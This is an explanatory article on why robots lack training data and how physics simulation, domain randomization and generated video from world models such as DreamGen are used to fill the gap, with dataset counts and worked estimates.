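# Simulation and generated video as answers to the shortage of robot training data

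## What robots learn from and how large the shortage is

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data instead of following motions an engineer programmed. The result is a policy, a model that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In recent years many laboratories have tried to build policies the way companies built chatbots, by training one large neural network on as many examples as they can find. Chatbots could learn from the text people had spent decades putting online. There is no comparable record of how arms and hands move objects, so roboticists have to collect the data or generate it. They can generate it with physics simulators, which compute how objects move and collide, or with neural networks that produce video.

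The shortage of robot training data is worse for manipulation, meaning the handling of objects, than for walking, flying or driving. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, nearly every company that makes humanoid robots already teaches them to walk in simulation, but simulation works less well for teaching them to pick things up.

### What one demonstration contains

Robots usually learn manipulation from demonstrations, each a recorded run of a task. To demonstrate folding a towel, for example, a person moves a pair of "leader" arms through the fold while a pair of "follower" arms copies the motion on a real towel. Roboticists call this teleoperation. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares it to puppeteering, except that a computer can log the exact position of every motor throughout. The demonstration consists of this log and the synchronized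 camera footage.

*FineART* (2026), a collection of two-armed tasks, films each run at 30 frames a second with four cameras: one above the table, one low down where contact shows best, and one on each wrist. It also records the joints 300 times a second. Policies usually receive less data than this. Those in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) take in three small images and 14 joint values, seven per arm, at each step, and run at 30 steps a second. At that rate, a two-minute towel fold comes to 3,600 steps, 10,800 images and about 50,000 joint values. Two minutes is a realistic length, since the runs that Allshire and colleagues released average a little over a minute and a half, and those in *FineART* average about two and a half minutes.

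Neither description mentions touch sensors. RH20T, a dataset that Hao-Shu Fang of the University of Maryland began in 2021, does include force, sound and touch for more than 110,000 robot runs of tasks such as plugging in USB cables. Fang told Davison, for *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, that he added these recordings because they let a model learn when contact begins and how it develops, which a camera alone cannot show. So even a good demonstration may omit part of what the person folding the towel would feel.

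Imitation learning turns the record into a series of prediction problems. In the training loop that Potter (2026) describes in *How to Train Your Robot*, the program gives the network the camera view and the robot's state at one moment of the run, and the network predicts the next movements. The program then compares that prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. In the setup of Allshire and colleagues, each prediction gives target positions for all 14 joints over the next 30 steps, or one second. Without a record of the operator's movements, the program has nothing to compare the predictions with.

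Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, attempts the task, and the training program scores each attempt and makes the better-scoring movements more likely. Nobody has to show the robot the right movement, but the robot has to succeed occasionally, or the program has nothing to reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer in a nail. Scoring only the finished job did not work. With extra points for intermediate steps, the robot learned in 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. When the researchers supplied 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the hammering looked better.

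### Why text and ordinary video do not serve directly

Written instructions for folding a towel are useful for teaching a policy what a folded towel is and which step comes next. But they contain no joint angles, so imitation learning has no movement to copy from them.

Video is closer to the data robots need. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry. But a policy trained on demonstrations needs the motion that produced each frame, and the footage shows only the result. Recovering a finger's three-dimensional path from flat images is hard, and current methods track hands and objects only approximately. Goldberg considers the errors too large for the recovered motion to be reliable for training.

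Even if someone solved that problem, the recovered motion would still belong to a human hand. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, writes that such footage lacks the joint torques, the feel of the object and the motor limits that apply to any particular robot. Several companies have therefore started to record people with cameras and position sensors on the head and hands. This removes most of the guesswork about where the hands went, but their path must still be mapped onto an arm with different proportions and a gripper instead of fingers. These recordings fall between web video and teleoperation, and counting them together with recordings of robots gives a misleading total for robot data.

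Teleoperation avoids all of this because it records the same robot that will do the work. But it is slow, since an hour of data takes at least an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of what operators record is useful for training. Operators also tend to work clumsily because they often cannot feel what the gripper is touching.

### Where the 100,000 years comes from

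In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, published a widely repeated estimate of the shortage. He wrote that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). He did not show the calculation, but credited it in a note to a 12 November 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

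The order of magnitude is easy to rebuild. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Potter says that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of them, so 15 trillion is a moderate starting point. Assume 1.3 tokens to a word and a reader who manages 250 words a minute and never stops to eat or sleep:

- 15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 11.5 trillion words
- 11.5 trillion words ÷ 250 ≈ 46 billion minutes, or about 770 million hours
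- 770 million hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 88,000 years

This leaves out the images and is still close to Goldberg's figure. In a news article, *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs*, Goldberg gives a slightly different account, basing the figure on how much text exists on the internet and how long a person would take to read it. That would give a much larger number. Potter cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of accessible, good-quality text, which would take about 1.75 million years to read at the same speed. The figure fits the editorial's account, which counts only the data used to train a model.

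The result depends a good deal on the starting assumptions. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumes a faster reader and unspecified "trillions" of tokens and gets 100 million hours, which he converts to 20,000 years, though reading nonstop would take closer to 11,000. The choice of language model matters even more. GPT-3, the 2020 model that led many people to believe that scale works, trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the arithmetic above, reading them would take about 1,750 years, a fiftieth of the headline number.

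For the robot side of the comparison, Goldberg used the largest dataset reported at the time, which he put at about one year of recordings. He did not name it, but the size matches the roughly 10,000 hours that, according to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Physical Intelligence collected in a year for its first general policy. Dividing 100,000 years by one year gives a ratio of 100,000, and Goldberg states the gap as "100,000x" in the abstract of a November 2025 talk at MIT, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*. The ratio is a better measure because readers could mistake the figure in years for a waiting time. Closing the gap would take that long only if the world kept collecting one year of robot data per year, and it already collects data faster than that.

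### How much data exists now

Most counts of robot data come from the organisations that collected it, and these organisations do not all count the same thing. The table compares a few of the largest counts with the 770 million hours from the reading calculation. The lower rows show recordings of people.

| Collection | Date | Hours | Recorded body | 770 million hours is larger by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
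| Open X-Embodiment (open, pooled from 21 institutions) | 2023 | about 2,000 | robots | 385,000 times | Davison |
| Physical Intelligence's first training set | 2024 | about 10,000 | robots | 77,000 times | It Can Think |
| Ambi Robotics | 2025 | about 193,000 (22 years) | robots | 4,000 times | Goldberg |
| Scale AI | 2025 | over 100,000 | mainly robots | up to 7,700 times | Davison |
| ABC-130K (open) | June 2026 | 3,553 | robots | 217,000 times | Allshire and colleagues |
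| Generalist | April 2026 | over 500,000 | people | up to 1,500 times | Generalist |
| NVIDIA Human-1M (a tenth of it open) | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | people | 770 times | O’Shei |

ABC-130K is the largest open collection made by teleoperation. It holds 134,806 runs of 195 tasks, including folding boxes and pulling credit cards out of wallets. Pooling datasets gives a team somewhat more data. *MM-ABC* (2026), a project on robots that move around while handling objects, combines 12 cleaned datasets covering 17 types of robot, for a total of 5,166 hours. The gap between public robot data and the data used to train language models is therefore still about as large as Goldberg's ratio suggests, or larger.

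Private collections are larger. Ambi's 22 years of recordings come from machines that sorted over 100 million packages in postal and warehouse facilities across four years. This is the largest total of robot recordings here, but it covers a very narrow range of activity. A manager at Scale AI, which sells training data, gave the company's figure and described teleoperators and self-driving collection robots working in homes and businesses. The company is also experimenting with recordings of people, according to Understanding AI, so some of its hours may belong in the lower part of the table.

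The half-million hours reported by the robotics company Generalist come from inexpensive devices that people wore during millions of activities, though the company has in effect called them the world's largest robot dataset. Generalist says the base model for its GEN-1 policy was trained on no robot data. NVIDIA's million hours were also recorded by people, as first-person video with tracked heads and hands, and the company has released 100,000 of them. An open dataset from the firm Build AI reached about a million hours of first-person video in April 2026, according to *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a list by the data-labelling vendor Labellerr.

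Figure, a humanoid-robot maker, may now have the largest private collection, though it has not published a total. Its *Introducing Index*, from August 2026, describes a phone app through which it pays people to film their chores. Uploads were arriving at 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that pace a million hours takes a little over three weeks, although Figure discards an unstated share as poor, fraudulent or repetitive. In raw hours, recordings of people are now within a factor of a thousand of the text used to train a large language model, and within a factor of about fifteen of the text used to train GPT-3. Recordings of robots are still thousands of times short of the larger of those two amounts, even on the most generous count.

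### What a count of hours leaves out

An hour of towel folding holds less information than an hour of reading. Language is dense, as Sawtell-Rickson remarks, whereas neighbouring frames from a robot's camera are nearly identical. The 3,600 steps of the towel fold nominally count as 3,600 training examples, but most of them barely differ from the one before.

It Can Think tries to allow for this by counting tokens instead of hours. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's language model Llama 2, and assumes that a robot filming at 10 frames a second yields one useful token per frame. A single robot working without pause would then need a little over 6,300 years. The post multiplies this by ten to account for idle time and worthless footage, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. That is close to Goldberg's number, but mostly by luck, because the result depends on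 the guess that only one token per frame is useful. The post concedes that a model processes an image as at least hundreds of tokens. If 100 of them were useful, the 6,300 years would become 63. Nobody has measured the right value, which probably differs between a robot that repeats one motion and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Counting hours also does not show how varied the data is. Ambi's machines have logged more than fifty times the hours of ABC-130K, but a policy trained only on parcels would be poorly prepared to handle a towel. Industrial robots in general produce a lot of motion data, but little of it is new. Figure has begun to publish variety alongside volume, reporting 373 tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments for every 1,000 hours. ABC-130K has 195 tasks across its full 3,553 hours. The two task counts are not strictly comparable, because there is no agreed rule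 for where one task ends and another begins, but they do point to a real difference between asking the public to film their housework and running a fixed list of exercises in a laboratory.

A small amount of the right variety in its training data can help a robot a lot, in ways that the total hours of data wouldn't predict. Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison about a robot that could pick up a Coke can even though its own data contained none. Its training had included data from other robots, some of which had handled Coke cans.

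How much a policy learns from a given number of hours also depends on its design. Allshire and colleagues trained several policies on the same private corpus of 7,000 hours and tested each in 50 trials of throwing plastic bottles into a bin. Three of the policies used the same pretrained model and the same small network for producing actions, but connected the two differently. One finished the task in 67% of its trials and another in 8%. The third never finished, though it got about 5% of the way on average. All the policies did badly at turning mugs the right way up, and the best succeeded in only 2% of its trials. Part of the apparent data shortage may therefore come from using the data poorly, though the mug results suggest that connecting the model and the network better will not solve every problem.

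The comparison with language models also leaves out what most policies learn before they see any robot data. As Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* notes, the field has for years built mainly on models pretrained on images and text. A policy made this way is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and it turns camera views and an instruction into movements. One of the two designs in Allshire and colleagues starts from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that can already recognise a towel and read the word "fold". In a sense, the 770 million hours of reading are already partly in the robot, but not in a form it can use without further training. When Allshire and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the part that produces actions, the policy performed poorly, so they had to retrain the whole model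 on movement.

Generalist instead trained GEN-1 from scratch on its recordings of people. About one hour of robot data per task was enough for an average success rate of 99% on a set of simple jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. Policies without the pretraining averaged 19%. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that GEN-1's successor succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of data per task. These jobs are short and simple, and the models had already trained on an enormous amount of physical experience. Still, the results make it hard to say what the 100,000 years would be a target for. The number of robot hours a policy needs depends on what it learned beforehand, and no one has established that this number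 has to match the hours a person would spend reading a chatbot's training text.

Pertsch does not think recordings of people will be enough. He told Davison that models will still need a large amount of robot data to learn the precise details of fine control. The shortage looks hardest to fix for those details, which any substitute for robot data has to supply.

### The candidate substitutes

Physics simulators compute motion and contact from equations, so a virtual robot can practise a task millions of times with every action recorded. However, a policy trained in simulation may perform worse on a real robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Video world models are neural networks that learn from footage to predict future camera frames. Developers can use them to generate new scenes of a robot at work, then estimate the actions that would have produced those scenes. The third option is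 to keep collecting real data from teleoperators, people wearing sensors or, as Goldberg prefers, robots that already do useful work.

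## The case for physics simulation

Advocates of simulation think a policy can be trained without a simulator that perfectly matches the real world. If a robot practises in enough simulated worlds, each with slightly different physics, objects and lighting, they expect it to handle the real world as one more variation. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a simulation project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), told Understanding AI that his team had bet on overcoming the sim-to-real gap "with large amounts of diversity in simulation". Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, extends the argument to the robot's body, expecting that a model that has had to adapt to enough simulated environments and robots will also adapt to real ones.

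The other half of the case for simulation is about quantity. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) argues that robots need trillions of examples, that real-world collection cannot supply them soon, and that reaching 100 trillion runs would take years even if everyone on Earth collected data. That estimate seems right, since it comes to about 12,500 runs per person, or three and a half years at ten a day, but the post does not explain why robots would need so many. Skild pretrains on internet video as well as simulation, then uses some real data to prepare the model for each customer.

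*MolmoB0T* (2026), the paper by Krishna's team on the Ai2 project, describes object-handling policies trained without any real robot data. It concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of large, varied and open simulations, more than any gap that simulation cannot close.

### How a simulator computes motion

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. At each step it finds which objects are touching, works out the forces between them, and updates every speed and position. For a robot that touches nothing, the update is a form of Newton's second law, which Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, write roughly as follows:

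M × v(next) = M × v(now) + (τ − b) × Δt

Here v lists the joint speeds, M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, τ is the motor torque, b covers gravity and the forces that come from rotation, and Δt is the time step. Computing free motion is nearly a solved problem. An ordinary processor can do it for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds.

Contact is much harder to simulate. Under the textbook rules, rigid objects cannot overlap, their surfaces can push but not pull, and the contact force disappears once they separate. Friction follows Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force to the pressing force times a coefficient, μ. When an object slides, friction acts in the opposite direction.

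The physics of contact changes abruptly when a fingertip on a mug goes from sticking to slipping or lifting off. The simulator has to work out which of these happens at every contact, and the force at one contact affects the others. The resulting equations are hard to solve and sometimes have infinitely many solutions. Simulators therefore solve an easier problem, and different simulators make different simplifications.

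Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main methods to compare them. Bullet and PhysX, two widely used physics engines, have relied on a method that approximates Coulomb's limit with a four-sided pyramid instead of a round cone, so the friction on a sliding object depends partly on its direction. MuJoCo and Drake, two simulators popular in research, keep the cone but relax the rule about separation, so sliding objects push on each other across a small gap equal to the time step times μ times the sliding speed. With a time step of 0.002 seconds and a μ of 0.5, an object sliding at 0.5 metres a second would float 0.5 millimetres above the table. A gap that size would hardly matter for a robot's foot but might for a plug entering a socket. MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, by an amount chosen to make the equations easier to solve and not from measurements of the material.

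Developers accept these errors for speed. Shorter time steps would reduce some of them but take longer to compute. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its robot simulator, most of the speed comes from running thousands of copies of a scene on a graphics processor (GPU) and keeping their data in its memory. The developer builds the scene once, and the software copies it. The policy directly reads and writes the state of all the robots as one large array. Older simulators lost time moving data between the GPU and the main processor. Removing that step cut the training time for complex tasks from days to hours.

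### Where the movements come from

A simulator computes the consequences of a movement, but something else has to choose the movement. One option is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which thousands of simulated robots learn by trial and error at once. The training program can score their performance using quantities that are hard to measure on a real robot, such as the exact speed of its body. The policy receives only the sensor readings it will have on the real robot.

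Policies trained by trial and error in a simulator also often learn movements that work only because of the simulator's mistakes and would be impossible on a real robot, as Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues note in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017).

The alternative is to write a program that performs the task, record it, and train a policy on the recordings by imitation learning, as *MolmoB0T* does. For each run, the program picks a task and some objects, tries grasps from a precomputed library until it finds one the arm can reach, and then carries out the movement phase by phase. It adds random errors to the arm's actions so that the recordings cover more situations, and it retries failed grasps. Both features give the policy examples of recovering from mistakes, which error-free demonstrations would lack.

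The Ai2 team produced 1.7 million runs this way. Understanding AI puts the total at 5,704 hours, 60% more than the teleoperated runs in ABC-130K. The average run therefore lasts about 12 seconds. No one had to steer a robot, but someone did have to write a script for each type of task: picking things up, putting them down, and opening doors and drawers. A script for folding a towel would be much harder to write.

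### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is the standard way to add variety. Before each simulated run, the program draws new values for friction, mass, lighting and so on. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average over all the draws:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, ξ is one set of simulator settings, L is how badly the policy does under those settings, and E is the average. The developer chooses p, the distribution of settings. Peng and colleagues wrote the same objective as a score to maximize. They trained a policy for a robot arm to push a puck to a target, and randomized 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. The policy worked about as well on a real arm as in simulation.

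Holding a cup illustrates the tradeoff in choosing p. A robot holding a cup between two fingers has to squeeze with a force of at least the cup's weight divided by 2μ. For a 200-gram cup, that is about 0.8 newtons if μ is 1.2 and about 3.3 newtons if μ is 0.3. If training covers only values of μ near 1.2, the policy learns a gentle grip and drops the cup when the real surface is slippery. If training covers the whole range, a policy that cannot detect how slippery the surface is has to squeeze four times as hard as some cups need, which may crush a paper cup.

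*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies domain randomization to a laser, calls setting the range of variation by hand "inherently brittle" because a narrow range may not prepare the policy for real conditions. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) addresses the opposite risk, that too much variation makes the task so hard that performance collapses. Its method widens the distribution of simulated conditions as far as it can while keeping the policy's success rate in simulation above a chosen threshold. This removes some of the guesswork, but real conditions may still fall outside that distribution even when the success rate is high.

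A policy with a memory can avoid part of the trade-off. If the cup begins to slip, the policy can infer that μ is low and squeeze harder. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory of past movements so that it could work out the physics while acting. Pathak's argument also relies more on this kind of adaptation than on finding one movement that works in every world.

However, randomization can vary only what the simulator represents. Changing the friction coefficient μ, for example, will not make a rigid block deform like a sponge.

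### Building the scenes

A policy trained in one simulated kitchen may fail in another, so developers also need many simulated places and objects. The oldest method is to build them by hand. Scanning an object captures its shape but not its weight, friction or the way its parts move. Making a simulated Rubik's cube turn like a real one can take several weeks.

Procedural generation uses rules to automate most of this work. *MolmoB0T* used a library of more than 200,000 indoor scenes in which programs had arranged the rooms and furniture. Each run added objects for the robot to handle and varied the lights, surface textures, friction and camera positions. Once the rules exist, generating another thousand scenes takes little more than computer time. But the rules and the stock of objects limit the variety, so a household item that nobody has modelled will not appear in any scene.

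Reconstruction software can recover the shapes in a real room from photographs or video, and sometimes from a single image. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that recovering how things move is harder. A picture of a cupboard may not show which way the door opens, and methods that infer this from video still make substantial errors.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version. The company records the robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, turns them into a simulation, and then varies the clutter, physics, lighting and camera angle to make thousands of versions. The company reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations have worked on real robots. This approach still needs real data to build the simulator, but it can produce much more training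 data from each recorded task.

AI models can also generate a scene from a written description. Kairos-HomeWorld, from the Chinese start-up Ace Robotics and two research institutes, turns a one-sentence prompt into a simulated home. It draws a floor plan, adds 3D furniture, refines the result and then places the smaller objects (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots*). The average scene has more than 15 objects that a robot can handle. This could make it much easier to vary the layouts. It helps less with the physics, because a convincing picture of a frying pan does not show how heavy the pan is or how it slides.

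### The precedent of walking

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from walking robots. In March 2025 Figure described how it had trained a digital copy of its Figure 02 robot to walk over millions of attempts. Understanding AI reports that the company got years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that the resulting policy worked on the physical robot. The policy needed no real robot data, which is called zero-shot transfer.

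Unlike Figure, which trained a policy for one body, Skild tried to train one for any body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) used randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels, and varied their joints, weight and motor settings. The policy gets no description of the robot it controls, so it has to infer this from how the body responds. It can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement, including earlier falls.

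Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten existing robot models that had not appeared in training. On average, it covered 96% of the distance to a goal, compared with 99% for policies trained specifically for each robot. A policy trained the same way but with an older type of memory covered only 37%, so varied training was not enough, and the network also had to be able to use it.

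The same policy also ran, without any tuning, on four real Unitree robots. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports that the training used 100,000 simulated robots and about a thousand years of simulated time. It also describes some harsher tests. In one, engineers cut off a four-legged robot's lower legs. At first the robot stepped in place, but after seven or eight seconds it began to swing its thighs in much larger arcs and could move again. With a controller trained only for that robot, it flipped over. In another test, a four-legged robot that started upright fell twice before it balanced on its third try. These results are impressive, but they are single demonstrations, and the post gives no success rates for them.

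In NVIDIA's *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set out to train one policy that could make a humanoid walk, crawl, dance and box. Each of these skills would normally need its own scoring rule. They instead fitted 700 hours of recorded human motion to the body of a Unitree G1 robot and scored the policy on how closely it followed the recording at every moment. After removing motions the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs, they had 611 hours, or just over 100 million frames.

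The largest version has 42 million parameters, which is tiny next to a language model. Luo and colleagues trained it for a week on 128 GPUs, or about 21,000 GPU hours. Each GPU ran 4,096 simulated robots, so more than half a million practised at once. Each robot took 24 steps in each of 50,000 rounds of training, at 50 steps a second, for a total of about 3.5 million hours, or 400 years. Yuke Zhu, one of the project's leaders, put the figure at thousands of years in a June 2026 talk, according to Leiphone's *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*. Even 400 years is about 18 times Ambi Robotics' 22 years of real recordings.

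Luo and colleagues then played 124 motions on the real robot, once each. It completed 123, compared with all 124 in simulation. The test for success was fairly loose, since the robot's body, hands and feet only had to stay within 25 centimetres of their intended heights. But the robot also tracked positions well, with the average error across the body rising only from 22.3 millimetres in simulation to 25.7 on the real robot. The error in the upper body barely changed, but at the feet, which touch the ground, it nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres.

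Increasing the policy's size also helped, although the smallest version, with 1.2 million parameters, was already good. On types of motion absent from training, it succeeded 98.0% of the time in simulation, compared with 99.6% for the largest.

SONIC used a simulator to turn 611 hours of recorded human motion into 3.5 million hours of robot practice. The simulator let a robot with a different body practise the movements without falling over in a laboratory. Because people supplied those movements, SONIC does not show that a simulator can replace recorded experience altogether. For walking and whole-body control, though, the result is very close to what advocates say simulation can do.

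### Why handling objects is harder

Walking is well suited to simulation. A walking robot usually touches the world only with its feet, on ground that barely moves, and its developers know the dimensions of its body and can measure its motors. SONIC's policy uses readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors rather than a camera, so the simulated world does not need to look realistic. Scoring is also simple, because the program can check at every step whether the robot is upright and moving as it should.

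Flying involves even less contact. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones that trained in simulation and went on to beat human champions at racing.

A robot that handles objects has few of these advantages. Nobody has measured the weight and friction of the things it handles, it touches them in several places at once, and it usually has to find them with a camera. Small errors can also have large effects. Peng and colleagues point out that friction can vary across the surface of a single object and a slight change in where a robot pushes can send the object somewhere quite different.

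Aljalbout and colleagues list the physical causes of the sim-to-real gap. These are the ones that matter most for an arm:

| Source of error | Usual simplification | On the real robot | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at points and follow a simple friction law | Surfaces deform, and friction changes with speed | The object slips or the grasp becomes unstable |
| Objects | Everything is rigid | Cloth, food and packaging bend or squash | The object moves in ways the policy never practised |
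| Motors | Torque arrives instantly | Motors lag, gears have play and battery voltage drops | Movements are late, weak or jerky |
| Control software | Commands reach the joints unchanged | Filters, delays and safety limits alter them | The arm does not go where the policy sent it |
| Cameras | Ideal lenses and simple noise | Glare, distortion and gaps in depth readings | The robot misjudges where the object is |

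Developers can address most of these. They can measure a motor's delay and copy it into the simulator, or randomize the simulated delay. They can use depth images, which are easier to simulate realistically than colour ones. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that the simulator does not have to be perfect, because a policy can tolerate some difference between simulation and reality and still perform about as well in both.

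Errors in simulating contact and deformation are harder to fix, because the equations themselves may be wrong. Some simulators, including Isaac Lab, can model cloth and soft objects, but World Labs notes that cables, packaging and tools still deform in ways that simple models do not fully capture. Researchers can train a neural network to correct a simulator's predictions, but they need recordings of how the real objects behave, so they still have to collect some of the real data they hoped to avoid.

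The hammering experiment in the previous section shows how friction and scoring can together cause trouble. According to Understanding AI, the robot's grip was awkward partly because the simulator did not model friction well, and the grip would probably have failed on a real hammer. Scoring only the finished job failed because random movement almost never finishes it. Suppose hammering takes six steps in the right order, and random movement has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting each one right. The whole job would then succeed once in a trillion attempts. Extra points for intermediate steps make the odds much better, but someone has to design them for each task. In walking, by contrast, almost any small improvement raises the score, so the program always has something to reward.

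Training robots to manipulate objects in simulation is still possible. In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomization to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. But that took a large effort for one object, and household robots will have to handle thousands.

SONIC's developers still used real data to teach the humanoid to handle objects. To have it walk to a table, pick up an apple and put it on a plate, they collected 300 demonstrations by teleoperation and trained a vision-language-action model on them. The model predicted where the head and hands should go, and the policy trained in simulation moved the body to match.

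The Ai2 team is betting that simulation can also supply training data for hand movements. So far it has worked only with rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, which it thinks current simulators model well enough. In a passage quoted by Understanding AI, the team describes inserting parts, handling cloth, rope or food, and working with liquids as open problems. It expects the same method to work for these tasks as simulators improve. Most experts who spoke to Understanding AI were less optimistic.

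## The case for video world models

Advocates of video world models think most of the experience robots are missing already exists in the daily lives of billions of people, and that robots mainly lack a way to learn from recordings of it. Joel Jang, a research scientist at NVIDIA, makes this argument at length in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026). Jang helped lead DreamGen and DreamZero, two of the main attempts to put the idea into practice.

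Jang compares robot data with the text and photographs used to train other AI systems. That text and those photographs cover a huge range of situations because people produced them for their own reasons, while robot demonstrations cover only what a researcher decided to record. The world's eight billion people are awake about 16 hours a day, handling objects and moving around, which adds up to about 128 billion hours of physical experience daily.

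Jang imagines recording 100 million of those hours, about what humanity accumulates in just over a minute. That would be a hundred times NVIDIA's collection of first-person video and about an eighth of the 770 million hours it would take to read a large language model's training text. Jang expects the field to train a model on that much footage within a few years. At the upload rate Figure reported in August 2026, one company would need more than six years to collect that much.

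Most policies learn to map camera images directly to movements. Jang calls this approach "a dead end" because such a policy cannot learn from footage without recorded movements, and what it does learn fits only one robot and camera position. A video world model doesn't need recorded movements because it learns by predicting the next frames, which the video already contains. To predict what happens when someone tips a full cup, the model has to learn something about how liquids behave.

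Jang also likes that people can watch the predicted frames and judge whether the model understands the task. But Jang calls the pixels proof of understanding, which is too strong. In their survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can generate a plausible future while getting the contact between objects wrong or losing track of an object. A convincing clip of a hand untying a shoelace doesn't show that the same motion would untie a real shoelace.

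Yuke Zhu, who leads Jang's group at NVIDIA, advises against relying on any one kind of data. In the June 2026 talk that Leiphone transcribed, he described robot data as a pyramid, with a huge base of human video, a middle layer of synthetic data and a small top layer of real robot data. He called the world model a sponge because it can absorb all three, taking general physical knowledge from internet video, controlled variety from synthetic data and the details of a task from robot runs.

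Zhu thinks failures may be the most important data a world model can learn from. A policy trained to copy its data would copy the mistakes too, whereas a world model can learn from a failed run that pulling the wrong part of a bow tightens it. Zhu also acknowledged that nobody has found the final recipe. Leiphone's introduction says he concluded that a generated run is worth almost as much as a real one, but the edited transcript doesn't include that claim.

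### How a network generates video

Most current video models start with random noise and turn it into video step by step. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models as World Models*, describe the common version, called flow matching. An encoder first compresses the frames into a much smaller set of numbers. During training, the program blends each of these numbers with a random one:

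x(t) = t × x(video) + (1 − t) × x(noise)

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished video). The network receives the blend and predicts the difference x(video) − x(noise). Suppose a number in the video is 0.8 and the corresponding noise is −0.4. At t = 0.5, the blend is 0.2 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Adding half of 1.2 to the blend gives 0.8, the original number. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the network predicts.

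The network can also take other inputs, such as a starting image, a written instruction or a list of robot movements. The main uses in robotics differ in what the model receives and what it predicts. Let o be the current and recent camera views, c the instruction, V the frames that follow and A the robot's movements during those frames. Then p(V | o, c) is the probability of each possible video, given the views and the instruction.

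### Generating demonstrations

Developers can use a video model to produce synthetic demonstrations. This takes two networks, one for the video and one for the movements:

p(V | o, c), then p(A | V)

In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) further trained an open video model, WAN2.1, on 2,884 runs of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down. This taught the model what the robot looks like and how its arms can move. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters so that the model would not forget what it had learned from internet video.

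To generate video of a robot untying a shoelace with DreamGen's method, someone would put a laced shoe in front of the robot, take a photograph and type "untie the shoelace". The video model would then generate a clip of the robot doing it. Moving the shoe and taking another photograph would give a different clip. Untying a shoelace was not one of DreamGen's tasks, but Jang and colleagues generated 50 clips for each new type of action, such as pouring water or ironing a shirt.

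The clips contain no record of the robot's movements, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, has to recover them. It receives two frames and predicts the movements that led from one to the other, then moves forward one step and repeats until it has labelled the whole clip. It is trained on real robot runs, where the correct movements are known.

DreamGen's inverse dynamics model estimates how a robot's arms moved between two images. It does not receive the instruction or the robot's joint readings, and it needs no knowledge of the task, so it has much less to learn than a policy does. Jang and colleagues trained one only on pick-and-place runs and used it to label clips of hammering, wiping and folding. The method could therefore, in principle, teach a robot a task that no operator has demonstrated.

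The last step is ordinary imitation learning on the labelled clips. The clips still lack joint readings, so the program uses zeros in their place. Jang and colleagues trained only on generated clips for new types of action, and mixed in real demonstrations where they had them.

Jang and colleagues also tested a way to train on video without knowing any robot's true movements. A different network compresses the change between two frames one second apart into a short code called a latent action. This network can learn from footage of people as well as robots. But a motor can't execute the code directly, so they used recovered movements in most of their experiments.

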